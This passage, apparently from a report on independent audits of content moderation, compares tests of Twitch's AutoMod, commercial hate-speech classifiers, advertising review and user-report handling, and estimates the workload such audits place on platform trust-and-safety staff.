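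On dual use, Shukla and colleagues argue in the statement that the alterations are already well documented and that anyone determined to spread hate on Twitch probably knows them. This is true of the methods in general, but the paper also gives an example of each alteration and how often AutoMod caught it. The researchers believe that nobody had studied automated moderation on Twitch before, so this breakdown was new. They could have published only an average detection rate and shown the examples and individual rates to Twitch and the reviewers. In their favour, any streamer can open a quiet channel and try messages on AutoMod, which makes closed tests possible but also lets abusers rehearse in private.

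The researchers call it an "unfortunate, unlikely possibility" that they made more work for the developers of Twitch's moderation tools, but they offer no evidence that it was unlikely. The bans may have been entirely automatic, in which case the test itself made little work for the staff. But the researchers also say in the same statement that they contacted Twitch before publication so that it could "take appropriate action", and any action would have made work for the same developers. That work may well have been worth doing, and saying so would have been more accurate than calling extra work unlikely.

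Shukla and colleagues notified Twitch, whereas none of the 2026 platform studies described earlier reports notifying the platform it tested. But their statement does not say when they wrote, what they sent, how long Twitch had to respond or whether it replied. They finished testing in January 2025, and the conference where they published the paper opened on 27 July, so Twitch could have had almost six months or only a few days. Twitch does not appear to have responded in public, though it may have answered privately or changed the filter. If the statement had given the date and said whether Twitch replied, readers could have told whether this was coordinated disclosure or a courtesy message.

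The paper also links to a public repository with its code and data. Most of the comments in the data were already public. The code is more useful because it automates sending messages to AutoMod and recording the verdicts. Other auditors could use it to check the results or see whether Twitch has improved, and an abuser could use it to test messages in bulk.

Neither could run the original version for long. Twitch had announced in its *Legacy PubSub deprecation and shutdown timeline* that it would shut down PubSub, the feed the third bot used, on or soon after 14 April 2025. Twitch's *product lifecycle* page still lists PubSub as deprecated, one step short of decommissioned. Its replacement, EventSub, covers the same events, so a competent programmer could adapt the code. Still, an audit that depends on a platform's own tools can become hard to repeat within months, for reasons unrelated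 to the audit.

### Testing the services that platforms use

Smaller websites often send each comment to a commercial moderation service instead of building their own filters. The service returns scores for categories such as insult, threat or hate. The website sets the thresholds and decides what to do with comments that score above them.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five of these services: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language service, and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They made about five million queries between March and August 2024. Their four datasets included SBIC and ToxiGen, which the Twitch audit also used. The other two, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain more openly hateful language. They ran the main comparisons in the spring and again in the summer, with consistent results.

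The table converts their error rates for two of the datasets into recall and true negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments: recall | Civil Comments: true negative rate | SBIC: recall | SBIC: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.9% | 92.5% | 74.9% | 87.1% |
| Google | 98.2% | 41.6% | 77.6% | 49.7% |
| OpenAI | 74.4% | 82.9% | 46.6% | 91.0% |
| Microsoft | 71.9% | 79.6% | 58.0% | 68.0% |
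| Perspective | 79.1% | 96.7% | 45.0% | 78.2% |

All five services caught less hate in SBIC, where much of it is implicit. Most did even worse on ToxiGen, where Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements. Google had high recall, but it also flagged more than half of the innocent comments in each of the table's two datasets.

Perspective's results show how much a company's own test can overstate its product's performance. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where AUC is the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen hateful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets they tested.

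AUC also helps distinguish a poor classifier from a badly chosen threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 although it caught only about a quarter of the hate. It ranked the statements fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate, with some additional false alarms. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, which is close to chance, so no threshold would have worked well.

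### Why the services made these errors

An earlier test of hate-speech classifiers, HateCheck (Röttger and colleagues, 2021), measures separate abilities, such as recognising that a writer is quoting hate to condemn it. Engineers can see from the results which ability needs work, but not from a single recall figure. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had fewer problems on HateCheck than freely available models did, but it still had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). HateCheck did not cover implicit hate or dialects.

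Hartmann and colleagues looked for causes in two further experiments. In one, they compared the scores of almost 35,000 pairs of sentences, most of them short and artificial, that differed only in the group named, for example "gay" or "straight". Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it much more than "LGBTQ+" did. Terms for Latino people often lowered it. OpenAI's service was the least affected overall.

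In the other, they masked words and measured the change in score to estimate how much each word had contributed to a wrong decision. This took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and to Microsoft. Names of minority groups were among the words that most often caused harmless text to be flagged. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful text pass.

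Two of the researchers then read and classified 2,014 of the errors. Counter-speech made up between 6% and 9% of the wrongly flagged texts, depending on the service. Neutral mentions of a minority group made up 6% of the texts Perspective wrongly flagged and 27% of those Microsoft wrongly flagged. Implicit hate accounted for between 19% and 28% of the hateful texts that the services missed.

In their reading, the two researchers also found mistakes in the benchmarks. Depending on the service, they judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful and that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were. They were unsure about a further 9% to 18%. Their agreement with each other was moderate to substantial, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.6. The Twitch audit's labels probably contain similar mistakes, since both audits used SBIC and ToxiGen, although the Twitch team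 chose its examples differently.

### No sign of notice to the providers

Hartmann and colleagues ask the providers for better guidance on thresholds and more openness about weaknesses, and they urge Google to recalibrate its service. They do not mention contacting any of the five companies before publication, although they finished testing in August 2024 and published in 2025.

Two of their results show what a reply might have added. ToxiGen contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, so a service's accuracy follows from its two error rates. The published figures are consistent for four of the services but not for OpenAI's. The paper gives it an accuracy of 70.3% but error rates that imply about 81%, a discrepancy OpenAI would have had good reason to notice. If the accuracy is right, OpenAI's service missed about 54% of the hateful statements, not the 33.2% in the paper.

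Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in a ToxiGen sample, of which 200 were hateful and 200 harmless. It did similarly badly on statements about disability. But the service also scores text for topics, and the paper lists "Religion & belief" and "Health" among its categories. The researchers chose the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them. If they included religion or health, a harmless sentence about Jews or disability could count as hate because the service had correctly identified its topic. The researchers report that the high error rate persisted across multiple configurations, which is evidence against this explanation. Google could have settled the question by looking at the settings.

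Giving notice would also have been more complicated than in Twitch's case, because other websites rely on a moderation service. The provider can retrain its model, but each website chooses its own threshold and would need to know which kinds of comment to send to a human moderator. An auditor cannot easily find and contact every website that uses a service such as Perspective, whose users have included the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Security researchers face the same problem when many products share a flawed component, but they can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. For a moderation service, the provider would have to pass the warning to its customers.

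Hartmann and colleagues call their results a snapshot of the services as they were in 2024, and designed their method so that others could repeat it. Repeating it would not necessarily show what had changed. Google disclosed the date and name of the model behind its service, and OpenAI disclosed a date. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw disclosed only a version number for the interface through which customers send text. A company can replace the model without changing that number, so customers may not know whether a published audit still applies to the service they are buying.

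### How the two designs compare

Neither design exposed users to hateful content, but testing a moderation service protects them more reliably. The service only returns a score for the text it receives, so there is no chat that a stranger could enter. A closed channel on a live platform protects people only as long as the researchers have set it up correctly and the platform does not change who can see it. In both cases, the researchers themselves were still exposed. This was probably worse for the team that tested the commercial services, because two people had to read some 2,000 misclassified texts, many of them hateful.

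Testing a commercial moderation service also takes up less of the company's staff time during the test. The researchers used the five services as offered, three of them at a listed price. Five million queries is a small load, given that Perspective alone handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The researchers who tested Twitch, however, had to break its rules and replace banned accounts, and Twitch staff may have spent time on accounts that threatened no one. A platform could prevent this by giving registered researchers test channels exempt from its fraud checks, though it would then know who was testing.

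The Twitch audit is much more realistic than the audit of commercial services. It tested a filter as streamers use it, with Twitch's own thresholds, and found a layer of screening that Twitch had not documented. Testing a commercial service can show that a score is misleading, but not what websites do with it. Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, advises against leaving decisions entirely to the tool, so a moderator may still correct its mistakes.

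Although the Twitch channel ran on the platform's real software, it had no regular viewers to report messages, no moderators reviewing the queue and no conversation to give an insult context. The researchers sent isolated comments, all in English, from bots with no history on the channel. They think, plausibly, that a more natural conversation would have made no difference to AutoMod, given how little it used context.

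## Tests on live platforms: advertisements, posts and user reports

Tests on live platforms cover parts of moderation that a closed channel leaves out, such as advertising review and the handling of user reports. They can also involve people who never agreed to take part. Auditors usually submit advertisements, track posts that are already public, or report posts and accounts, then record what the platform does.

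### Advertisements withdrawn before they run

Platforms review advertisements before publishing them, so an auditor can learn the decision without any user seeing the ad. The campaign group Global Witness used this method in ten investigations in 2022. Together with partner organisations, it submitted text that the platforms' rules explicitly prohibit, waited for the review to finish, and removed the ads before they appeared. For the Myanmar test, it used real hate speech against the Rohingya minority that a UN fact-finding mission had recorded.

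| Content of the ads | Approved by Facebook | Approved by YouTube | Approved by TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar: incitement to genocide (8 ads) | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ethiopia: incitement to genocide (12 ads) | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kenya: calls to ethnic violence (20 ads) | 100% in the end | Not tested | Not tested |
| Norway: hate speech and disinformation (12 ads) | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
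| Brazil: election disinformation (10 ads) | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brazil: election disinformation before the run-off | 50% | 100% | Not tested |
| US: election disinformation (20 ads) | 20% to 50%, by language and attempt | 0% | 90% |
| US: death threats against election workers | 90% in English, 60% in Spanish | None; account suspended | None; account suspended |

In Kenya, Facebook first rejected the ten English ads for reasons unrelated to the incitement. It invited the testers to revise them and then approved them all. Facebook also approved English ads in Norway, so weak moderation of less widely spoken languages cannot fully explain the approvals.

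Global Witness concluded that Facebook and YouTube protect users in the US better than users elsewhere. The best evidence is that YouTube rejected every election disinformation ad in the US and approved every one in Brazil. A comparison between Ethiopia and the US is weaker evidence because the ads contained different kinds of material.

These tests used too few ads to give precise approval rates. In the US, Global Witness submitted ten English and ten Spanish ads to Facebook, and tried again two days later from another account. Facebook approved three English and two Spanish ads the first time, and two English and five Spanish ads the second. The differences could easily be due to chance. Before the Brazilian run-off, Facebook also approved some ads that it had rejected earlier. A platform that tries to confirm such a finding by resubmitting the ad may therefore get a different result.

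These tests also end when the platform approves an ad, so they cannot show whether the platform would have caught the ad once it was running, for instance after a user complained.

Users were safe as long as the testers removed the ads in time. A mistake could have shown a call for genocide to the people it was aimed at, and the auditor would have paid for it. Platform staff had less protection, because a reviewer who opened one of these ads would have had no reason to think it was a test. Global Witness does not report whether software or people made each decision.

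Global Witness told Meta, Facebook's parent company, about the Ethiopian results. A spokesperson acknowledged that Facebook should not have approved the ads. Global Witness then submitted two more examples of hate speech in Amharic, and Facebook approved both. Two ads are too few to measure an improvement, but they show that Facebook was still approving some hate speech in Amharic after Meta had been told about the problem.

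### Advertisements that break no rule

Global Witness submitted only prohibited ads, so its tests could not detect over-moderation. Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested for that error in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Facebook and Google had begun requiring election advertisers to confirm their identities. The researchers measured how often the two companies wrongly applied these rules to ads unrelated to the election.

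They wrote software to produce ads that a careless reviewer might mistake for political ones. It took candidates' names from public records and found music albums by artists with the same surnames. It also generated ads for national parks and Veterans Day parades. Seven testers, all US citizens, then placed 477 ads between 17 September and 10 October 2018. They tried to run each ad for 48 hours, on a budget of one dollar or pound a day.

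Google blocked none of the 239 ads submitted to it. Facebook blocked 10 of 238, or 4.2%: seven of the 40 park ads, two of the 41 parade ads and one of the 157 album ads. Google's true negative rate was therefore 100%, but it would have been the same if Google had not enforced its rule at all. Matias and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their test whether Google enforced the rule accurately or did not enforce it.

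Facebook could have disputed some of the errors, because its rules also covered "issues of national importance" and each park ad urged people to visit before climate change destroyed the park. The researchers appealed two of the ten decisions and Facebook reversed both, which supports their reading of the rules but leaves the other eight decisions unchecked.

People could see the ads that the companies approved, but an ad for a record or a parade was unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers decided against testing prohibited political ads after considering the risks to four groups:

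- **Testers** might have faced legal trouble or lasting damage to their accounts. The researchers also dropped a plan to have testers seek authorisation as political advertisers, because the platforms' transparency reports would have revealed their identities.
- **Members of the public** might have seen ads that influenced their political views.
- **Platform staff**, many of them in insecure jobs, might have taken the blame for errors of the whole system.
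- **Researchers** worked for a non-profit university, and US law forbids such institutions to campaign for candidates.

Removing the ads before they ran, as Global Witness later did, would have protected the public but not the testers' accounts. The university's ethics board gave no guidance. It decided that the study fell outside its remit because findings about two companies at one moment were not general enough to count as research under the federal rules. The researchers still obtained the testers' consent, anonymised the data and limited how many people saw the ads.

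Both companies used software and human review, so staff probably handled some of the ads. The researchers do not report telling either company about the findings before publication. The only contact they describe, apart from the ads themselves, is the two appeals.

### Following posts that are already public

Auditors can study what other people have posted on a platform instead of adding posts of their own. In October 2023, Australians voted on whether to write an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, into their constitution. Reset.Tech Australia's *Is content over- or under-moderated in the Voice referendum debate?* (2023) examined whether platforms had treated one side's posts more harshly.

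The researchers recorded the latest 200 posts with the hashtag #VoteYes and the latest 200 with #VoteNo on both Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), for 800 posts in all. They checked each week for four weeks whether a post had disappeared, acquired a warning label or suddenly stopped gaining views. They compared any post that the platform might have acted on with the platform's rules, and counted it as possible over-moderation if it broke none of them.

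They found one such post among 400 on Facebook and eight among 400 on X. Seven of the eight on X supported the No side, but X may have suspended some of the accounts for being fake or for other reasons unrelated to the posts.

Reset.Tech Australia calls these figures overestimates, because people delete their own posts and the volunteers who run Facebook groups remove others. But the method also biases the figures downward, because a post that X blocked at upload could never have entered the sample. Rogers points out in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that platforms remove much content before publication. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 2%.

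Auditors can detect blocking at upload only if they know what someone tried to post, and the simplest way to know is to post it themselves. Matias and colleagues describe a 2014 study of Chinese censorship in which researchers tested whether they could post news articles about collective action on Chinese social media. But an auditor who posted threats this way would expose readers to any that the filter missed.

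Reset.Tech Australia also looked for under-moderation, this time on platforms including TikTok, by examining posts that broke the platforms' rules with misleading claims about the voting process. Depending on the platform and the type of claim, between 75% and 100% of these posts stayed up without a label or demotion after the platform became aware of them.

Following the hashtags exposed nobody to new content and made no work for moderators, who could not have known about it. But the test of misleading claims depended on the platforms' response, so it may have taken up reviewers' time.

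### Reporting posts and accounts

In a reporting test, the auditor finds content that appears to break the rules, reports it as an ordinary user would, and checks the outcome after a fixed period. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran this kind of test on X in 2023. According to UPI (2023), its researchers collected 300 hateful posts from 100 accounts on 30 and 31 August, reported them at once through X's official tools, and checked them again on 7 September. X had removed 41 of the posts, and 90 of the accounts were still active.

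In October 2026, researchers at the University of Bath published a larger test, of 455 TikTok accounts. TikTok answered 95.2% of their reports by saying that it had found no violation, and 83.5% of the accounts were still public after 14 days. The other 16.5%, about 75 accounts, were no longer public, even though TikTok had given a different answer to fewer than 5% of the reports. TikTok may have acted later on other evidence, or some owners may have closed their accounts or made them private. An auditor who recorded only which accounts were no longer public would have counted all of them as removed by TikTok.

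*X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), also from October and by the Washington-based Center for the Study of Organized Hate, separates proactive moderation, which X does before anyone complains, from reactive moderation, which is how X responds to user reports. The researchers used X's own search tool to find 464 posts by US-based accounts, then reported them all. Of these, 194 described Muslims as vermin, a disease or something similar, 160 called for people to burn mosques, and 110 called for people to kill Muslims.

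None of the posts used coded language or other ways of avoiding detection. This strengthens the finding about proactive moderation, because a simple search found explicit threats that X had left online. But the search could not find threats that X had already removed, so the 464 posts do not show what share of threats X missed. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate concluded that X enforced its rules inconsistently.

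Researchers who test a platform by reporting existing content add no harmful material to it, and they are the people most heavily exposed to the material they report. However, the tests can harm the people reported. If an auditor mistakes a joke or a quotation for a violation and the platform agrees, an innocent user loses a post or an account. Researchers also cannot tell from a reply of "no violation" whether a person or a program made the decision.

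An auditor can tell whether reporting makes a difference only by also following similar content that nobody reported. The World Jewish Congress attempted this comparison with 754 antisemitic posts that Jewish community members in Europe had logged between February 2025 and April 2026. According to Israel National News' *WJC study* (2026), platforms had removed 19.5% of the posts reported to them and 18.2% of the unreported ones.

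The comparison is too rough to support the Congress's conclusion that flagging made virtually no difference. Facebook had the highest share of flagged posts, at 76%, and the lowest removal rate, at 13.9%, so its posts lowered the overall removal rate for flagged content. Flagging could have helped on every platform and still have appeared useless in the combined figures. Users also chose which posts to flag, and may have chosen the ones they found most alarming.

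### When to tell the platform

As with test accounts, a platform that knew about one of these tests in advance could treat it differently, for example by sending the auditor's ads to its most experienced reviewers or handling a batch of reports about one subject first. Matias and colleagues warn that a platform may even be able to read messages between researchers and testers, and they suggest encryption.

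Telling a platform after the test does no such damage. Meta had already approved all twelve Ethiopian ads when it heard about them, and nothing it did afterwards could change that. For a retest, the auditor can use new items, as Global Witness did. Choosing the method beforehand also helps. Matias and colleagues publicly registered their analysis before they collected data, which leaves a company less room to argue that they picked the results they liked.

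User reports do not replace telling a platform about the findings before publication. When CCDH reported 300 posts through X's ordinary tools, moderators could judge each post, but the reports alone would not have shown them the overall removal rate. For X to check the finding, CCDH would have had to send it the list of posts, dates and outcomes after 7 September.

Elections leave little time to notify a platform and wait for a fix before publishing. Global Witness began its US test of disinformation ads in early October 2022, about a month before the vote. Under the 90-day deadline common in software security, Meta and TikTok would have had until January, after the vote, to fix the problem. For an election test, an auditor would need to notify the platform on the day the test results came in and publish within days or weeks.

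### Threats that are still online

Auditors can withdraw their own ads, but they cannot remove other users' posts, such as a call to burn a mosque. They should report such posts when they find them, which seldom damages the test. In a reporting test, the waiting period starts with the report. A test of proactive moderation has its result as soon as the researcher finds the post online. Only a study of how long unreported posts stay up requires leaving some unreported, and auditors could limit those to milder violations.

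Holding posts back to report them in a single large batch is harder to justify. The 464 anti-Muslim posts on X were dated from 10 January to 9 September 2026. An auditor gathering material over such a period can report each threat on the day it is found and check it a fixed number of days later, which gives the same measurement without the delay.

Auditors often find more posts than they report. In an earlier study, *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online in Wake of the US-Israel War*, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate counted 25,348 Islamophobic posts on X in six days. It reported 30 of them, and X removed 11. Reporting all of them would have overwhelmed the moderators, and many may have been offensive without being dangerous. An auditor with this many posts can report the explicit threats first and send the platform the rest in a single file.

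Reporting a post to the platform may also achieve nothing. Of the 232 posts in the World Jewish Congress data that called for harm to Jewish people, 151 were still accessible in May 2026. Six were copies of an Islamic State publication calling for attacks on synagogues, and users had reported all six to Facebook. When a platform leaves such a post up, the auditor has good reason to go to the police. The Congress wants national authorities to set up clear routes for referring antisemitic content that may be criminal.

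### What purposely chosen samples can show

TikTok has performed very differently in different tests. *Le contamos a TikTok que más de 100 cuentas venden droga* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, investigated accounts that sold an illegal drug or explained how to make it. The advocacy group Ultraviolet reported apparent grey-market sellers of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs. Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026) covers a test by the group StopAntisemitism.

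| Test of TikTok | What the testers reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maldita.es | More than 100 drug accounts, under TikTok's rules | TikTok found no violation in any |
| Maldita.es | 20 videos from those accounts, as illegal under EU law | 75% blocked |
| University of Bath | 455 accounts | 16.5% no longer public after 14 days |
| Ultraviolet | 202 accounts | 34% removed |
| StopAntisemitism, via Tech Times UK | Antisemitic profiles | 49% banned |

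These figures don't measure TikTok's overall removal rate, because the testers chose different subjects, interpreted the rules differently and waited for different periods. The two results from Maldita.es are the most informative because they concern the same accounts. TikTok blocked 15 of the 20 videos when the testers reported them as illegal, but left up the accounts that had posted them. A reporting test therefore measures the reporting channel as well as the moderators' judgement, so an auditor should try more than one channel before concluding that a platform ignores a type of content.

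Non-random sampling is a bigger problem for these audits than small samples. *When transparency falls short* counted 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight large platforms reported in the EU over eight months, 646 million of them by TikTok. The Bath researchers' sample had only 455 accounts, but a random sample of that size from all rule-breaking accounts would have been enough to estimate the share still public to within about four percentage points. No outsider has a list of all rule-breaking accounts, so auditors search for likely examples and end up with those that are easiest to find.

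For a second test of X in 2023, CCDH's researchers found 200 posts about the Israel-Hamas war by looking through the posts, likes and followed accounts of people already known for hate. They stressed that the sample was meant to test X's moderation, not to represent posts about the conflict in general (Euronews, 2023). Such a test can show that X left particular rule-breaking posts up after a report, but not how common such posts are or how X handles typical reports.

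Auditors who sample only rule-breaking content also cannot tell how stricter enforcement would affect legitimate posts and accounts. In *Pill Testing Groups Silenced by Meta and TikTok* (2026), AIVL, an Australian organisation for people who use drugs, complained that the two companies' automated systems had removed warnings about dangerous pills and suspended the accounts of drug-checking services. If TikTok responded to Maldita.es's Spanish test by filtering drug content more strictly, it might block more of these warnings. An auditor could check for this by adding drug-safety accounts to the sample and monitoring them without reporting them.

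### What platforms object to

X has made the most detailed objections. CCDH's *Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023) reported that 98% of the 200 posts were still online a week after its researchers flagged them to X. X replied that it mostly acts by restricting how far a post spreads, and it asked CCDH to engage with the company first, according to Weatherbed (2023) in The Verge. X had earlier complained that CCDH misrepresented how many people had seen the posts in the previous test, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023).

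The objection about reach is partly right. The Algemeiner's *X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (2025) describes a later study of 300 widely viewed posts that counted restrictions as well as removals. X had removed six posts and limited the visibility of 21, so counting only removals would have missed most of its actions. Still, X had taken action of any kind on only 36 of the 300.

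X may also have demoted posts without marking them. Nobody outside the company can tell from the public view count, because they do not know how many views a post would otherwise have had. Tech Policy Press suggests that X and its critics could both be right if the site has more hateful posts but fewer people see each one. Only internal data could show whether this is so, and X has never shared it.

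X's request that CCDH engage with it first is reasonable if it means sharing the findings before publication. X could then have told CCDH which of the 200 posts it had restricted, and CCDH could have published that count beside its own. If it means telling X about the test before it starts, CCDH could not have measured how X treats an ordinary user's report.

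## What tests and reports cost trust-and-safety teams

When an auditor shares findings with a platform, someone there has to read and check them. Staff may also have unknowingly spent time on the test itself. The researchers who tested Twitch's filter thought it unlikely that they had made more work for its developers, but gave no estimate. An estimate has to separate four burdens, because they fall on different people.

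| Cost | Who mainly bears it | Exposure to distressing material |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing test content | Reviewers, including contractors | High if the test uses real hate or threats |
| Investigating the report | Engineers, analysts and policy specialists | High for whoever rechecks the auditor's labels |
| Repairing the fault | Engineers, and reviewers who label new examples | High for the labellers, low for most engineers |
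| Answering the press and regulators | Communications, legal and policy staff, with help from safety managers | Low |

### Where the work goes

A threat sent by an auditor is as unpleasant to read as a real one. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), trust-and-safety staff described impatience, hypervigilance and despair after repeated exposure to such material. Some said that particular subjects troubled them less than they troubled colleagues, and that good managers assign work accordingly. An auditor who submits hate speech as an advertisement may bypass that arrangement, because the people who check advertisements may not expect it.

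Before investigating a report, a team has to decide whether it deserves attention that day. One investigator told Shulruff and Menking that, with six cases arriving in a day, the question was "who can I help right now?" An audit usually involves no identified victim who needs immediate help, so it can reasonably wait. When the team takes it up, policy specialists have to check the auditor's labels, and engineers have to rerun the messages and work out whether a classifier, a threshold or a written rule caused the errors.

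Trust-and-safety teams often need another department to fix a problem. An interviewee recalled that his team removed the Islamic State execution videos of about 2014 and 2015 one by one until it realised that users would keep uploading copies. The team then asked the engineers for a tool to find every copy. Other fixes fit into existing work. Teams already update their classifiers as new slurs appear, so they can add an auditor's examples to the next update.

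Public policy or government affairs staff usually deal with regulators, but they may ask trust-and-safety staff to join the meetings, according to *Why External Engagement Is Necessary*, by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). After an audit is published, the people best able to check its findings may therefore spend their time explaining them. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had seen colleagues rush out an answer under pressure and then have to reverse it. Others described threats and harassment, and most members of one team worked under aliases, so auditors have good reason not to name individual employees in what they publish.

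### What the interviews cover

Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current or former professionals between June 2023 and July 2024. Thirty-five lived in North America. Eighteen were directors, twelve were managers, and fewer than half had ever worked in content moderation or customer support, so the interviews are better evidence of how teams set priorities than of what it is like to read flagged posts all day. The researchers recruited people at professional events and through other interviewees, which probably favoured those most committed to the field.

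The interviewees complained of too few staff, poor tools, layoffs and critics who did not understand how little authority they had. Shulruff and Menking report no comments from them about independent audits. Some of the outside criticism may have come from audits, but the interviews don't distinguish it from criticism by journalists, politicians or relatives.

For *The End of Trust and Safety?*, Moran, Schafer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies about the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. The interviewees reported restructured teams and narrower mandates, which the researchers attribute largely to political pressure and executives' changed priorities. As a result, the team that receives an auditor's finding may no longer be responsible for the problem. But the study examined upheaval in the profession and did not measure how much an outsider's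 report adds to a team's burden.

Researchers also disagree about staff motives, which could affect how a team sees such a report. Protecting users was the most common motive among the people Shulruff and Menking interviewed. Shulruff and Menking contrast this with a 2023 study by Graham Denyer Willis, who drew on 64 interviews and concluded that trust-and-safety staff mainly protect their companies. A team focused on users might welcome evidence of a gap in its filter, while a team focused on protecting the company might pass it straight to the press office.

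Incentives at work may matter as much as motives. In *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), Menking, Elswah and colleagues describe how companies, universities and non-profits judge their researchers. Companies may count projects per quarter or look for an effect on the product. Academics can spend years on one subject, while non-profit researchers need media coverage to have influence. An employee who spends two weeks checking an outsider's figures may therefore have little to show for it at a performance review, and a non-profit that delays publication until the company fixes a problem may lose press interest. Menking and colleagues draw on their own experience of collaborating across these sectors, but an audit without the company's cooperation would probably be harder for both sides.

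### Reports from trusted flaggers

The closest parallel to an auditor's report is a report from a trusted flagger, an expert organisation that a national regulator accredits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Platforms must give priority to trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations and then held an online workshop. Regulators had accredited 46 organisations when the researchers began recruiting.

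One flagger described finding a violation, saving the evidence, writing a report, splitting it into smaller ones, logging each submission and then watching for the content to disappear. The accreditation brought no extra money. One organisation spent more than 200 hours just applying, and another added the work to an employee's existing duties.

Every platform had its own form. Meta accepted 20 links at a time, and another platform accepted ten, through a page that expired after an hour. The University of Bath's TikTok test involved 455 accounts. Submitting a list that long would take 23 submissions at Meta's limit and 46 at the other platform's. The sender has to prepare each batch, and a person or automated system at the platform has to acknowledge and close it.

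One flagger suspected that platforms made reporting difficult on purpose because removals cost them revenue. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms, so they cannot say whether the limits save staff time, prevent misuse or serve no purpose. For the same reason, their study documents the burden of sending a report much better than the burden of receiving one.

### Staffing at Meta in 2026

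The staff who receive reports are also changing. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside companies for content enforcement and more on advanced AI. Those companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta planned to use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content and to keep people on the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

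By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Financial Times had reported that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). That target measures workload, so it doesn't translate directly into the 90% staff cut in Hutchinson's headline.

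Meta also cut jobs in its integrity teams, which do trust-and-safety work, as part of the 8,000 job cuts it announced in May, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital-rights network APC. The company considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%, but it cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents performed worse than expected, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). That plan covered the whole company, so the 60% figure is not specific to moderation.

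In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate the company's platforms, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One employee had repeatedly tried to raise an issue with certain teams, then discovered that those teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

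Meta rejected the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, and that users could appeal. Both accounts could be true, because the employees complained especially about nuance in languages other than English, and an average can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Employees who talk to a newspaper are also likely to be among the more dissatisfied.

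This kind of automation should reduce the burden of auditors' tests, because fewer people will have to read test content. It may increase the burden of their reports, because if few people remain who can explain why a filter made an error, each investigation takes up more of their time. An outsider with a report is also unlikely to find the right team if employees cannot.

### An estimate in hours

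None of these studies measured how long a platform takes to handle an audit, so the estimates here assume that a person checked every item an auditor submitted or reported, taking one minute for an advertisement or post, five minutes for an account and ten minutes for a ban. Software probably made many of these decisions, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

| Test | Items for staff to check | Reviewer hours |
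|---|---|---|
| Five commercial moderation services | None | 0 |
| Twitch's AutoMod | About 30 banned accounts | 5 |
| Non-political advertisements on Facebook and Google | 477 advertisements | 8 |
| Anti-Muslim posts on X | 464 posts | 8 |
| University of Bath test of TikTok | 455 accounts | 38 |

TikTok reported 646 million moderation actions in the EU over eight months, which is about 2.7 million a day, or 455 every 15 seconds. Software takes many of those actions, so a fairer comparison would use only human decisions. If people made 1 in 100 of them, they would make nearly 27,000 a day, and the Bath reports would equal 1.7% of that daily number. TikTok's figure also leaves out everything that reviewers looked at and left alone.

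The load could still be heavy for the people who receive it. Reviewing all 455 accounts would take a ten-person specialist team nearly two-thirds of its day if each member reviews for six hours a day. A test in a language that only two reviewers read could occupy them for most of a week.

Investigation probably takes longer than review in most audits. If an auditor sends a platform 1,000 test messages, two policy specialists who each spend 30 seconds on every message will need about 17 hours in total. An engineer might need another two working days to reproduce the results and look for causes. The total, about 33 hours, is roughly four times as long as reviewing the 464 posts on X. If the auditor reports only a percentage and a few examples, the engineer first has to build a test set. Repair time varies too much to estimate this way, since a fix may mean changing one threshold or retraining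 a classifier in several languages.

### Overload and understaffing

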